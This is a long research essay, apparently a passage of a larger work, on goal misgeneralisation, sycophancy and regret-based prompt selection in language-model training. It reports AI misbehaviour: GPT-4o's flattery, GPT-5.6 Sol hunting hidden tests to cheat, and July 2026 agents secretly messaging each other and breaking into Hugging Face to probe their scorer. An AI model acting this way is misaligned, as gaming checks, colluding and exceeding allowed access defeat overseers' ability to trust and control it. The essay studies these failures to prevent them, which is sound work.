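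The full method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases across all agents, or 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored runs in which the agent reached neither object. They had also used these agents' behaviour to fit the method, but its average error was hardly larger on training histories left out of the fitting. A version that used only the last training stage did worse, at 77.28% and 71.69%. A version that used both stages but not their order scored 87.10% and 78.58%, so the order mattered little on average, although it had a strong effect when the two goals shared a feature.

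Like the red cross, an answer that confirms a user's correct belief has two features, correctness and agreement. If pretraining has already made the assistant value correctness, RLHF on such answers mostly strengthens that value and leaves agreement weak. If pretraining has made it value agreement, the reverse happens.

This analogy has several limits. The maze agents start from random parameters, so the first stage resembles pretraining only loosely. Brown and Young used one type of network with 4.8 million parameters and one algorithm, and trained each agent only once. They also knew the relevant features in advance, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model might value. Their method assumes that values add up, but an assistant might value agreement with experts and not with beginners. They did not vary how often training separates one feature from another,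 so the results can't show how many mistaken users it would take to overcome an early preference for agreement.

### When pretraining supplies the proxy

Pretraining may favour a proxy goal. Much text is polite, flattering or aimed at readers who already agree, so a model that learns to predict it can learn to agree with its reader as easily as it learns to be right. Knowing what its designers want does not make a model pursue it. A more knowledgeable model makes fewer mistakes out of ignorance, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes is likely to come from its goal.

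The maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues support both sides of this dispute. When the dish was more conspicuous than the cheese, ordinary training was much more likely to teach the wrong goal, so the learner's bias mattered a great deal, as the pretraining view predicts. But regret-based training was less sensitive to that bias, which makes it attractive to a developer who doesn't know how pretraining has biased a model.

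The appeal of regret-based training depends on how likely ordinary training is to produce the agreeing assistant and how many users are mistaken. Suppose regret-based training produces the clumsy assistant, which loses 0.01 on every prompt, while ordinary training produces either a flawless assistant or one that always agrees. If half of the users after release are mistaken, the agreeing assistant loses 0.425 on average. Regret-based training then has the better expected result if the chance of getting the agreeing assistant is above 0.01/0.425, or about 2.4%. If only 1% of users are mistaken, the agreeing assistant loses 0.0085 on average, which is less than the clumsy one loses. A developer would then choose regret-based training only out of special concern for the users who get wrong answers.

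### An experiment that could decide

To find out how much pretraining decides, researchers would have to vary a language model's starting habits separately from the share of prompts that distinguish the goals. Before reinforcement learning, they could fine-tune copies of one model to correct mistaken users 90%, 50% or 10% of the time. They would then train every copy on questions with known answers, so that the reward is correct, with mistaken users in 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the prompts. All runs would stop at the same average reward.

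If pretraining decides which goal is learned, the copies that start at 90% should keep correcting mistaken users at about that rate, even when training includes no such users. An unmodified pretrained model should also end up correcting mistaken users in most runs. If the copies instead correct less often as they earn rewards for agreeing with correct users, a good starting point offers little protection. The copies that start at 10% would test the opposite case. If they learn to correct mistaken users when only 0.1% of users in training are mistaken, neither the initial bias nor the rarity of the prompts is much of a danger. If the share has to be 10%, a model that pretraining has biased towards agreement would probably keep agreeing with mistaken users under ordinary RLHF, and researchers could test whether regret-based training corrects this with fewer such prompts.

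Habits learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to change than those learned in pretraining. A stricter version of the experiment would therefore pretrain some small models on text in which people often correct one another and others on text in which people often agree.

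## What language models do when proxy and intended goal separate

Language models have competently done the wrong thing in laboratory tests, in safety evaluations and in a released product. Few of these failures bear on whether averaging rewards leaves proxy goals in place. A failure supports the argument that it does only if the training reward was correct in the situation where the model failed, the situation was rare in training, and the model remained competent. If the reward was faulty, the model did what training taught it to do, and if the situation was common, rarity can't explain the failure.

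Competence matters because confusion and a wrong goal need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Better predictions would probably make a confused agent behave better, but if the agent judges its plans by a biased standard, they could help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. In the mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could check for competence by scoring agents on the proxy goal. For language models, Shah and colleagues suggest a looser test, which counts a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning gets it to do the task well quickly compared with learning it from scratch.

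### Two early cases

In an early example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each, a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as "j + o − 6", after asking the user for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but it still output a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied, although the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

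Gopher was competent, since it could do the sum. But the ten samples were only text in its prompt, so there was no training reward to average. Expressions without unknowns were also absent from the samples, rather than just rare. The example shows that a language model can follow a pattern in its examples even when a written instruction contradicts it.

InstructGPT's detailed answers to harmful questions are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues list them as goal misgeneralisation, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* treats the example as speculative. The answers are goal misgeneralisation if the contractors would have preferred a polite refusal and the reward model had learned this, because the reward would then have been correct. But OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so on some prompts they may well have preferred the harmful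 answer.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to the reward. OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

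A made-up example shows how a change of weights can reverse what training teaches. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 above the honest one. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more whenever

0.5w > 0.3(1 − w),

that is, when w is above 0.375. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.40 would be enough to make training favour flattery, even though neither signal had changed.

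On this account, the update is a case of reward misspecification, because the honest answer received a lower reward than another answer once OpenAI combined several signals for the same prompt. This would have happened however common the prompt was. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so other causes may have contributed.

The update does show how good overall results can hide a proxy. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

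### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. One of the clearest examples is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the research organisation METR tested on software tasks. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task didn't allow. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks, the model looked for the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

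METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours |

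METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, but they show how much a model's score can depend on the scoring rule. An automatic scorer that missed the cheating would rate the model far higher than one that caught it, and would reinforce the cheating if developers used it in training.

METR tested the finished model, so its tests can't show whether training rewarded cheating or how often the model had a chance to cheat during training. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

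METR warns against reading too much into a drop in cheating by later models. A model that misbehaved much less might have learned the intended goal or learned to avoid detection. METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title,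 adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so findings about motives are less certain than the basic sequence of events.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report on it, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

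An impossible task distinguishes two goals that otherwise lead to the same behaviour. An agent that wants to do the work as intended can only try and then report failure, while an agent that wants a passing score still has a reason to look for another way to get one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when their tasks were harder and they had longer to work.

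OpenAI then reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had sometimes earned a reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, submitted a copy and received a positive reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In other tasks, the intended tools were missing or broken, and agents earned rewards by going beyond the limits of the task. This behaviour also increased during one of the runs.

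The scorer in the test had a similar weakness. Agents believed it would check how they had obtained an answer, and they spent much of their effort making cheating look legitimate. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so a shortcut the agents had found within hours would have passed. That makes the reward faulty by Langosco and colleagues' criterion.

Rarity may still have contributed to the incident, which OpenAI describes as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. But training sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour in similar situations, so more of the same training could have made the problem worse. When OpenAI later ran the test with the prompts and software it uses in its products, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

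### How the cases compare

| Case | Reward correct where the model failed? | Situation rare in training? | Model still competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's needless questions | No training reward involved | Absent from the ten samples | Yes |
| InstructGPT's harmful answers | Disputed | Unknown | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | No, on OpenAI's account | Unknown | Probably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
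| The agents of July 2026 | Not always | Unknown | Yes |

None of these cases tests the argument about averaging. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating might have tested it if the model's training had always punished cheating, but there is reason to doubt that it did. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident had been gaming their training tasks, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in that incident.

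The July incident also suggests a proxy goal, getting the highest score, that regret-based training can't detect. An agent with this goal departs from what its designers want only when the scorer is wrong. In those situations it still earns the highest reward available, so an adversary looking for high regret would pass over them.

Repairing a faulty scorer makes the task a useful training example, because cheating on it then earns no reward. But an agent that notices the repair can stop cheating on that task and continue wherever the scorer is still faulty. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still occur.

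### Unanswerable problems as a direct test

A direct test would keep the reward correct and vary only the share of prompts that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) came closest to this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They took about 40,000 competition maths problems and had another language model make some of them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. With every problem, they instructed the model being trained to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an ordinary problem or "I don't know" to an altered one, and 0 for anything else.

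The intended goal was to solve the problems that have answers and decline the others. A model that always gives an answer follows a proxy goal, since always answering is also the best policy on every ordinary problem. Shi and colleagues do not describe their results this way, but their set-up fits the definition well. They trained four small models by reinforcement learning to maximise expected reward, with altered problems making up 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training set.

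Training on ordinary problems alone made the models less willing to decline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the questions in one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. With 1% altered problems, the results were about as bad. Averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions, no model declined more than about a quarter of them. At 10%, three of the four models changed dramatically:

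| Model | Unanswerable maths problems declined, with 0% and 10% altered problems in training | Lowest share tested at which the model declined most unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 30% |

The threshold was therefore between 1% and 10% for three models, and between 10% and 30% for the fourth. This is close to the range in the mazes, where ordinary training needed between 1% and 10% distinguishing levels, but the tasks are so different that the similarity could easily be due to chance.

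The new behaviour also spread beyond maths. Qwen2.5-7B declined 1% of unanswerable factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) after ordinary training, but 94% after training with 10% altered maths problems. Training on distinguishing prompts of one kind can apparently correct a proxy on prompts of another kind, which is encouraging because developers can't anticipate every situation.

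Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged about 13% to be faulty, for example because the problem still had an answer. These faults can't explain why the models kept answering at 1%. On every altered problem, faulty or not, the models were rewarded only for declining, so the faults would have made them too cautious.

The models that always answered could still solve ordinary problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to decline at a share of 30% without losing accuracy on those problems, so it was able to decline even though it rarely did at a share of 10%.

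### Why 1% was not enough

The result at 1% is what we would expect from the averaging argument. Always answering the altered problems lowers average reward by at most 0.01. The models averaged only about 35% to 55% accuracy on ordinary test problems. If their training scores were similar, they lost around half of the available reward on ordinary problems, so the averaging theorem's condition, α ≤ ε, holds easily.

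However, the condition also holds at 10%, where three models learned to decline, so it can't by itself explain the failure at 1%. Several explanations are consistent with the experiment.

The 1% runs may have been too short. Each run had 200 training steps with 1,024 problems per step, so a 1% run contained about 2,000 altered problems, counting repeats, and a 10% run about 20,000. At shares of 10% or more, the two models already trained to follow instructions often stopped improving at this task within the first 50 steps. By then, a 10% run had used about 5,000 altered problems, which a 1% run would have needed 500 steps to reach. In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, the speed of learning is proportional to the share, so a longer run might have succeeded at 1%. Researchers could test whether the share or the number of altered problems matters by keeping the number fixed and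 adding more ordinary problems.

Incomplete training might not be to blame at all. When a model can see which kind of prompt it has, the share of each kind doesn't affect the best response. But a missing number in a competition problem can be hard to spot. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and it solves answerable problems of this kind with probability p. Declining earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q)p. Declining is the better choice only if

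q/(1 − q) > p.

Suppose p is 0.5. If 1% of problems are unanswerable, the odds that a problem is unanswerable are 1 to 99 before the model reads it. The model should then decline only if the problem contains signs that are about 50 times as common in unanswerable problems as in answerable ones. If 10% are unanswerable, signs 4.5 times as common are enough. So even a model that maximised expected reward exactly might answer many unanswerable problems when they make up only 1% of the total, because it would lose too many correct answers by declining.

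The same reasoning implies that a model will be too cautious when unanswerable problems are common. If half the problems are unanswerable, a model with p = 0.5 should answer only when problems that look like the one it faces are at least twice as common among answerable problems as among unanswerable ones. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary problems fell from about 55% to 45% when half the training problems were altered.

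But uncertainty probably isn't the whole explanation. After training with 10% altered problems, Qwen2.5-7B declined 73% of the unanswerable problems in Shi and colleagues' test set, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of answerable problems, stayed at 70%. Many of the altered problems must therefore have been fairly easy to recognise. A model that exactly maximised expected reward would have declined the most obvious ones even with only 1% altered problems in training.

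Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have failed at 10% because it almost never declined to answer. The program sampled one answer per problem. If the model had declined one time in ten thousand, it would have been rewarded for declining on only about two of the run's 20,000 altered problems.

### Fewer examples are enough when training supplies the answer

An older experiment on supervised fine-tuning, where every training example comes with the right answer, found lower thresholds. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, the intended rule was whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but the training sentences that fit this rule also contained the word "the", so looking for "the" was a proxy for checking the verb. The researchers built 20 such tasks, with the proxy always a superficial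 feature such as word order or capital letters. Distinguishing sentences, on which the two rules disagreed, made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples and always had the correct label.

They compared models that had learned from different amounts of text before fine-tuning:

| Text used in pretraining | Share of distinguishing examples at which the intended rule began to win |
|---|---|
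| 1 million words | No complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already under way at 0% |

These figures combine all 20 tasks, which varied widely. The models rarely used sentence length as a shortcut, but they strongly favoured capital letters over grammar. In a task that set capital letters against irregular past tenses, the model with the most pretraining needed only ten sentences in 10,000 that distinguished the two.

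The experiment helps test whether pretraining decides which goal a model learns. More pretraining consistently reduced the number of distinguishing examples a model needed, but even the most extensively pretrained model often chose the superficial rule without any. In separate tests with no proxy available, most models could use the grammatical features, and Warstadt and colleagues left out results from those that couldn't. Models with little pretraining still preferred the superficial rule when both were available, so knowing the intended feature was not enough to make a model use it.

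Part of the gap between these thresholds and those of Shi and colleagues may come from the training method. Take a prompt with two possible responses, and let p be the probability that the model gives the correct one. Supervised training minimises −log p, and reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 maximises p. If z is the logarithm of the odds of the correct response, the strength with which each method pushes z upwards is

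supervised training: 1 − p

reinforcement learning: p(1 − p), on average.

When p is 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099. A supervised example pushes the model 100 times as hard because it supplies the correct response, while reinforcement learning can reward that response only when the model produces it. The difference is greatest when the model almost always follows the proxy. It can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between the two studies, since they also used different models, tasks and amounts of training.

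Supervised results may be more relevant to the reward model, which also learns from labelled examples, but even there a few distinguishing examples may not be enough. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study by Clymer and colleagues, who trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on others. Neither a reward model's accuracy on the original kind of data nor the inclusion of a few examples of the new kind predicted how well it would handle the new kind.

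Of these, only Shi and colleagues' experiment tests the averaging argument in reinforcement learning on language models, and it used an automatic check instead of a reward learned from human comparisons. Neither it nor the work on RoBERTa gives a threshold for RLHF. A small extension would make the result much more informative. Researchers could train the same models for longer with 1% altered problems, and compare them with models trained on the same altered problems more often because a program selects problems with high regret. The best possible reward on every problem is known to be 1, except where the alteration is faulty, so the program could calculate regret directly.

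## Estimating the best reward a prompt allows

Most prompts to a chat assistant have no checkable answer, so nobody knows the best reward they allow. Calculating regret on such a prompt requires both this maximum and the model's average reward. The average is easy to estimate by sampling answers and scoring them. The maximum is hard to find because it is the highest score any text could earn, and no program can score every possible text. In a maze, by contrast, a shortest-path program could find the best reward.

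The score of any text is a lower limit on the maximum. Most estimates of regret therefore use the highest score in a collection of texts as the maximum. If the collection contains no good answer, this method underestimates regret, even if the model is failing badly.

### The best of a few samples

The cheapest source of texts is the model itself. A program samples n answers to the prompt and calculates

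highest score among the n answers − average score of the n answers.

GRPO already samples and scores a group of answers to each prompt, so this costs almost nothing extra.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and the model answers correctly with probability p. Its true regret is 1 − p. The highest score among n answers is 1 unless all n are wrong, so on average the estimate is

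1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p.

This is too low by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the sample contains no correct answer.

An assistant that corrects mistaken users once in 1,000 answers has a true regret of 0.999 on their prompts, but a sample of 16 answers contains a correction only 1.6% of the time. The estimated regret is about 0.94 when the sample contains a correction and zero otherwise, so it averages about 0.015. The table compares this estimate with the true regret at several success rates. It also includes p(1 − p), a score called learnability that many training methods use to choose prompts.

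| Success rate p | True regret | Best of 16 minus average | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The best-of-16 estimate of regret is highest when the model succeeds about 17% of the time, and it falls towards zero as the success rate does. An adversary using this estimate would usually rank a prompt the assistant gets right half the time above one it almost never gets right, although the true regret on the first is only about half as large. If training on prompts from correct users strengthens the assistant's habit of agreeing, the true regret on prompts from mistaken users rises while the estimate falls.

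Larger samples help, but they soon take a lot of compute. If the assistant corrects users once in a thousand answers, the program needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correction. A collection the size of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would then need 93 million answers every time the program updates its estimates. If the assistant corrected users only once in a million answers, a single prompt would need 3 million.

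Reward models give graded scores, so 16 agreeing answers would rarely tie exactly, and the estimate would measure the small differences between them. Suppose the answers score between 0.05 and 0.15, with an average of 0.1, while a correction would score 0.95. The estimated regret is 0.05, but the true regret is 0.85. Poems written for another prompt might score between 0.4 and 0.9, with an average of 0.65. Their estimated regret would be 0.25, so the adversary would choose the request for a poem.

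### The best score on record

A program can also use the max-latest estimate from the mazes, which compares the model's current average with the best score on record. It stores only one number per prompt. If training visits a prompt ten times and samples 16 answers each time, the record covers 160 answers. For the assistant that corrects users once in 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one sampled answer is a correction rises from 1.6% with 16 answers to about 15% with 160. After the first correction, the estimate stays close to 1 as long as the assistant keeps agreeing.

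The record of past scores is most useful if the model used to behave better. For example, it would include high scores for an assistant that often corrected users early in training, before it settled into agreeing with them. But a newly written prompt has no past scores, which is a problem for methods such as ACCEL that keep creating new prompts. The record can also be misleading when the model has had better luck in ordinary situations than in others, as happened in Keys and Chests.

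### Value networks and near misses

In games, researchers often estimate regret with the critic, or value network, which predicts future reward. Rutherford and colleagues, who found that the usual estimates track success rate rather than regret, examined two of them. One is MaxMC (maximum Monte Carlo):

(1/T) · Σ_t (R_max − V_t)

where R_max is the best reward on record, V_t is the critic's prediction at step t, and T is the number of steps. The other is positive value loss, which averages how much better the agent did than the critic predicted and counts every disappointment as zero.

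These formulas may explain why the estimates favour levels the agent can already solve. If the agent has never solved a level, R_max is zero and an accurate critic also predicts about zero, so MaxMC is about zero. On a level the agent has mastered, R_max is 1, and MaxMC is positive whenever the critic predicts less than 1. Positive value loss is even less like regret, because it is high where the agent does better than expected. An assistant that always agrees with a mistaken user, and whose critic expects this, scores zero on both estimates.

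Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate that can also learn from near misses. Suppose an agent reaches a point from which it would probably succeed, then makes a mistake. The best possible agent could have followed the same path to that point, so it could have earned at least the reward so far plus the expected reward from there. If the same action always has the same result, and leaving aside any discount for delay, this gives

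regret ≥ max over t of (reward up to step t + V_t) − V₀

provided that the critic is accurate. The condition about actions holds when a model writes a single answer, because adding a particular word to a text always produces the same longer text.

For example, an assistant might begin a reply to a mistaken user with "Actually, water boils at", after which it would complete a correction 90% of the time. If this reply ends up agreeing with the user, and the assistant's overall correction rate is one in 1,000, the formula gives a regret of at least 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899, so the program finds the problem even though it has sampled no corrections.

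However, an assistant with a settled habit rarely produces near misses either. If one in 1,000 answers ends in a correction, at most two in 1,000 can reach a point where a correction is at least as likely as not. Sixteen answers therefore have at most about a 3% chance of including one that reaches such a point, compared with a 1.6% chance of including a correction, so even a perfect critic would help only a little.

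Real critics make errors, and one whose estimates are too high could give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. If developers applied this rule to text, a near miss would score zero until the assistant had corrected the user at least once.

The new estimate did work well in mazes where some levels could be solved only by fetching a key and unlocking a door. Random generation rarely produced such levels. On test mazes that required the key, agents trained with prioritised level replay did extremely badly with either of the older estimates but much better with the new one. The researchers also trained a program to build each maze while the agent explored it. Agents trained this way did better still, although training took about four times as long. These experiments measured whether agents learned a difficult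 skill, not whether they pursued the right goal.

### Why learnability ignores a settled proxy

Because the estimates were poor, Rutherford and colleagues chose levels by learnability instead. They reason that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product, learnability, is the expected improvement. When the best reward is 1, learnability is also the true regret multiplied by p. If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the regret is 0.999 but learnability is about 0.001.

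Their method trains on a mixture of high-learnability levels and random ones. To test it, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the ones it handled worst. The method beat both prioritised level replay and ACCEL on simulated robot navigation, and it also did best when agents were compared on their worst mazes. But learnability did poorly in the mazes with keys. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because it uses only the outcome of an attempt and not the path the agent took.

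Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralisation. They thought it might help if it led to more training on distinguishing situations. Based on the formula, this seems to depend on timing. While an assistant still corrects a fair share of mistaken users, those users' prompts have high learnability, and extra training on them could stop agreement from becoming a habit, but once the assistant almost always agrees, their learnability is close to zero.

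### How language-model training chooses prompts

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, mainly to save computing time. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained small models on maths questions. At each step, they drew usually four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained it on those with the highest estimated learnability. Across five combinations of algorithm and data, this method raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points and matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

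They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that for several common algorithms the improvement from one small update is at most learnability times another factor. So a low score on a settled proxy isn't just an estimation error, because the model does learn little from such prompts.

Other methods follow similar reasoning. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only prompts with intermediate success rates, and *LearnAlign* (2025) selects training data by learnability. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reports that random noise outweighs the learning signal when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%.

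All of these methods give low priority to questions that the model nearly always fails. That makes sense if the questions are too hard, but an assistant that agrees with mistaken users also fails on those users' prompts. The method of Foster and colleagues uses eight attempts per question. For the assistant that corrects users once in 1,000 answers, all eight would fail 99.2% of the time, and the method would then estimate learnability as zero.

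Because that method draws new samples, it could still find a response in which the assistant happens to correct the user. Newer methods save time by predicting success rates before sampling, so they could miss such responses. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to make these predictions and share information between prompts. If that model learned that the assistant fails when users are mistaken, a program that selects prompts of intermediate difficulty might stop sampling those users' prompts.

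A method that tracks its uncertainty is less likely to do this. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes one, MoPPS, that keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate and draws from it when choosing prompts. If all success rates start out equally likely, the average estimate after 16 failures is 1/18, or about 5.6%, so MoPPS would still try the prompt occasionally.

A buffer of difficult prompts may also work less well for text than for mazes. Foster and colleagues found that language models overfitted heavily when the program refreshed its buffer of selected questions only periodically. They also mention an earlier attempt to use prioritised level replay with language models, which did no better than ordinary training.

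### A regret game for RLHF prompts

The most direct attempt to bring regret to RLHF is eva, a method that Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, present as a game between two players. A "creator" chooses and writes prompts with high estimated regret, and a "solver", the language model in training, learns to answer them. In the version that trains in separate rounds, each round works as follows:

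1. The solver writes six answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The estimated regret is the highest score minus the lowest.
2. The creator draws a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with high estimated regret.
3. A language model rewrites the chosen prompts, for instance by adding constraints, asking for more reasoning or moving to a related topic.
4. The program combines these new prompts with some of the old ones, in a ratio of four to one, and trains the solver on them.

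Another version updates the prompts continually during training and uses the highest score minus the average.

The researchers tested eva on Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Their main benchmark was Arena-Hard, which uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with an older GPT-4 model's answers. With DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, a round of eva raised the model's win rate from 51.6% to 60.1%. A round with the same number of new human prompts raised it to 59.8%. With RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, eva raised the win rate from 52.6% to 62.4%. That run used three times as many prompts as the baseline, all either original prompts or rewritten versions of them. With the same number of prompts as the baseline, eva's win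 rate was 57.3%.

Choosing prompts by estimated regret accounted for only 2.6 of the 8.5 points gained, since the DPO model reached 57.5% when the creator rewrote randomly chosen prompts. Choosing by the variance of the scores, the natural equivalent of learnability for graded rewards, gave only 54.8%. Variance and estimated regret were only weakly correlated, so the choice of formula can matter in practice even when both formulas use the same sampled answers.

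Ye and colleagues acknowledge that using the best observed answer instead of the best possible one biases the estimate. They expect the bias to shrink as the solver improves, but it may not if the model has settled on a proxy. If an assistant corrects mistaken users once in 1,000 answers, a sample of six answers will include a correction only 0.6% of the time. Also, when rewards are either 0 or 1, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is the same for a prompt the model gets right 999 times in 1,000 as for one it gets right once in 1,000.

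The method also treats the reward model's scores as correct and keeps the model fixed while the prompts change. The researchers suggest continually retraining the reward model in future, because eva can produce prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The published results measure general helpfulness, reasoning and knowledge, but none of the experiments separates a known proxy from the intended goal. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A round of eva changed TruthfulQA scores by less than one point in either direction. Higher win rates on Arena-Hard show that choosing prompts by regret can produce a more useful model, but a model could improve in this way and still agree with mistaken users.

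### Answers from a different source

To estimate regret on a prompt where the model almost never succeeds, a program needs answers from a source that doesn't share the model's tendencies, such as a rival model. Dennis and colleagues use a rival in their method, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design). They estimate regret as the rival's average reward minus the learner's, which is exact if the rival plays perfectly. The rival and the program that builds the environments both train to maximise this difference, while the learner trains to reduce it.

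If a language model corrects mistaken users once in 1,000 answers and a rival corrects them 90% of the time, the estimated regret would be 0.899. But if the rival is a copy of the same pretrained model, it may agree with mistaken users just as often, and the estimate would be zero. Rewarding the rival for beating the first model doesn't solve this, because the rival has to produce a correction before it can earn that reward. A rival with different pretraining is more likely to have different habits, but training a second large model is expensive.

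The estimates can also be noisy. In one experiment, Dennis and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own result minus the other's best result over several attempts. This seemed to produce less complex behaviour than the ordinary reward did, and they suspected that noise was the cause.

A developer could instead ask a human expert or a stronger model for an answer and calculate

score of the expert's answer − average score of the model's answers.

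This requires only one outside answer per prompt and doesn't depend on how often the model succeeds. If the expert's correction scores 0.95 and the assistant's agreeing answers average 0.1, the estimated regret is 0.85 on the first visit to the prompt. As long as the scores are correct, even a mediocre expert answer gives a valid lower limit on regret. Developers can also use the model's own samples, taking the highest score from either source.

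OpenAI came close to having such an estimate for InstructGPT when it shifted reward scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. But this compared the model with people across all prompts together, and estimating regret requires a comparison for each prompt. A stronger model could supply expert answers, but one trained on similar preferences may also agree with mistaken users, and developers of the most capable model have no stronger one to use. Human experts may do worse than the model on difficult tasks, in which case their answers don't show how much better it could do.

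Changing the prompt can sometimes get the model to produce the missing answer. A program could remove the user's opinion from the question, or add an instruction to check it, and then score the answers as replies to the original prompt. If the instruction raised the share of answers that correct the user from 0.1% to 30%, a sample of 16 answers would contain a correction 99.7% of the time. Someone who already suspects the proxy can easily write such an instruction. A general one, such as asking the model to list objections to its first answer, might work without that knowledge, but only for habits it happens to disrupt.

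### Rewards with a known maximum

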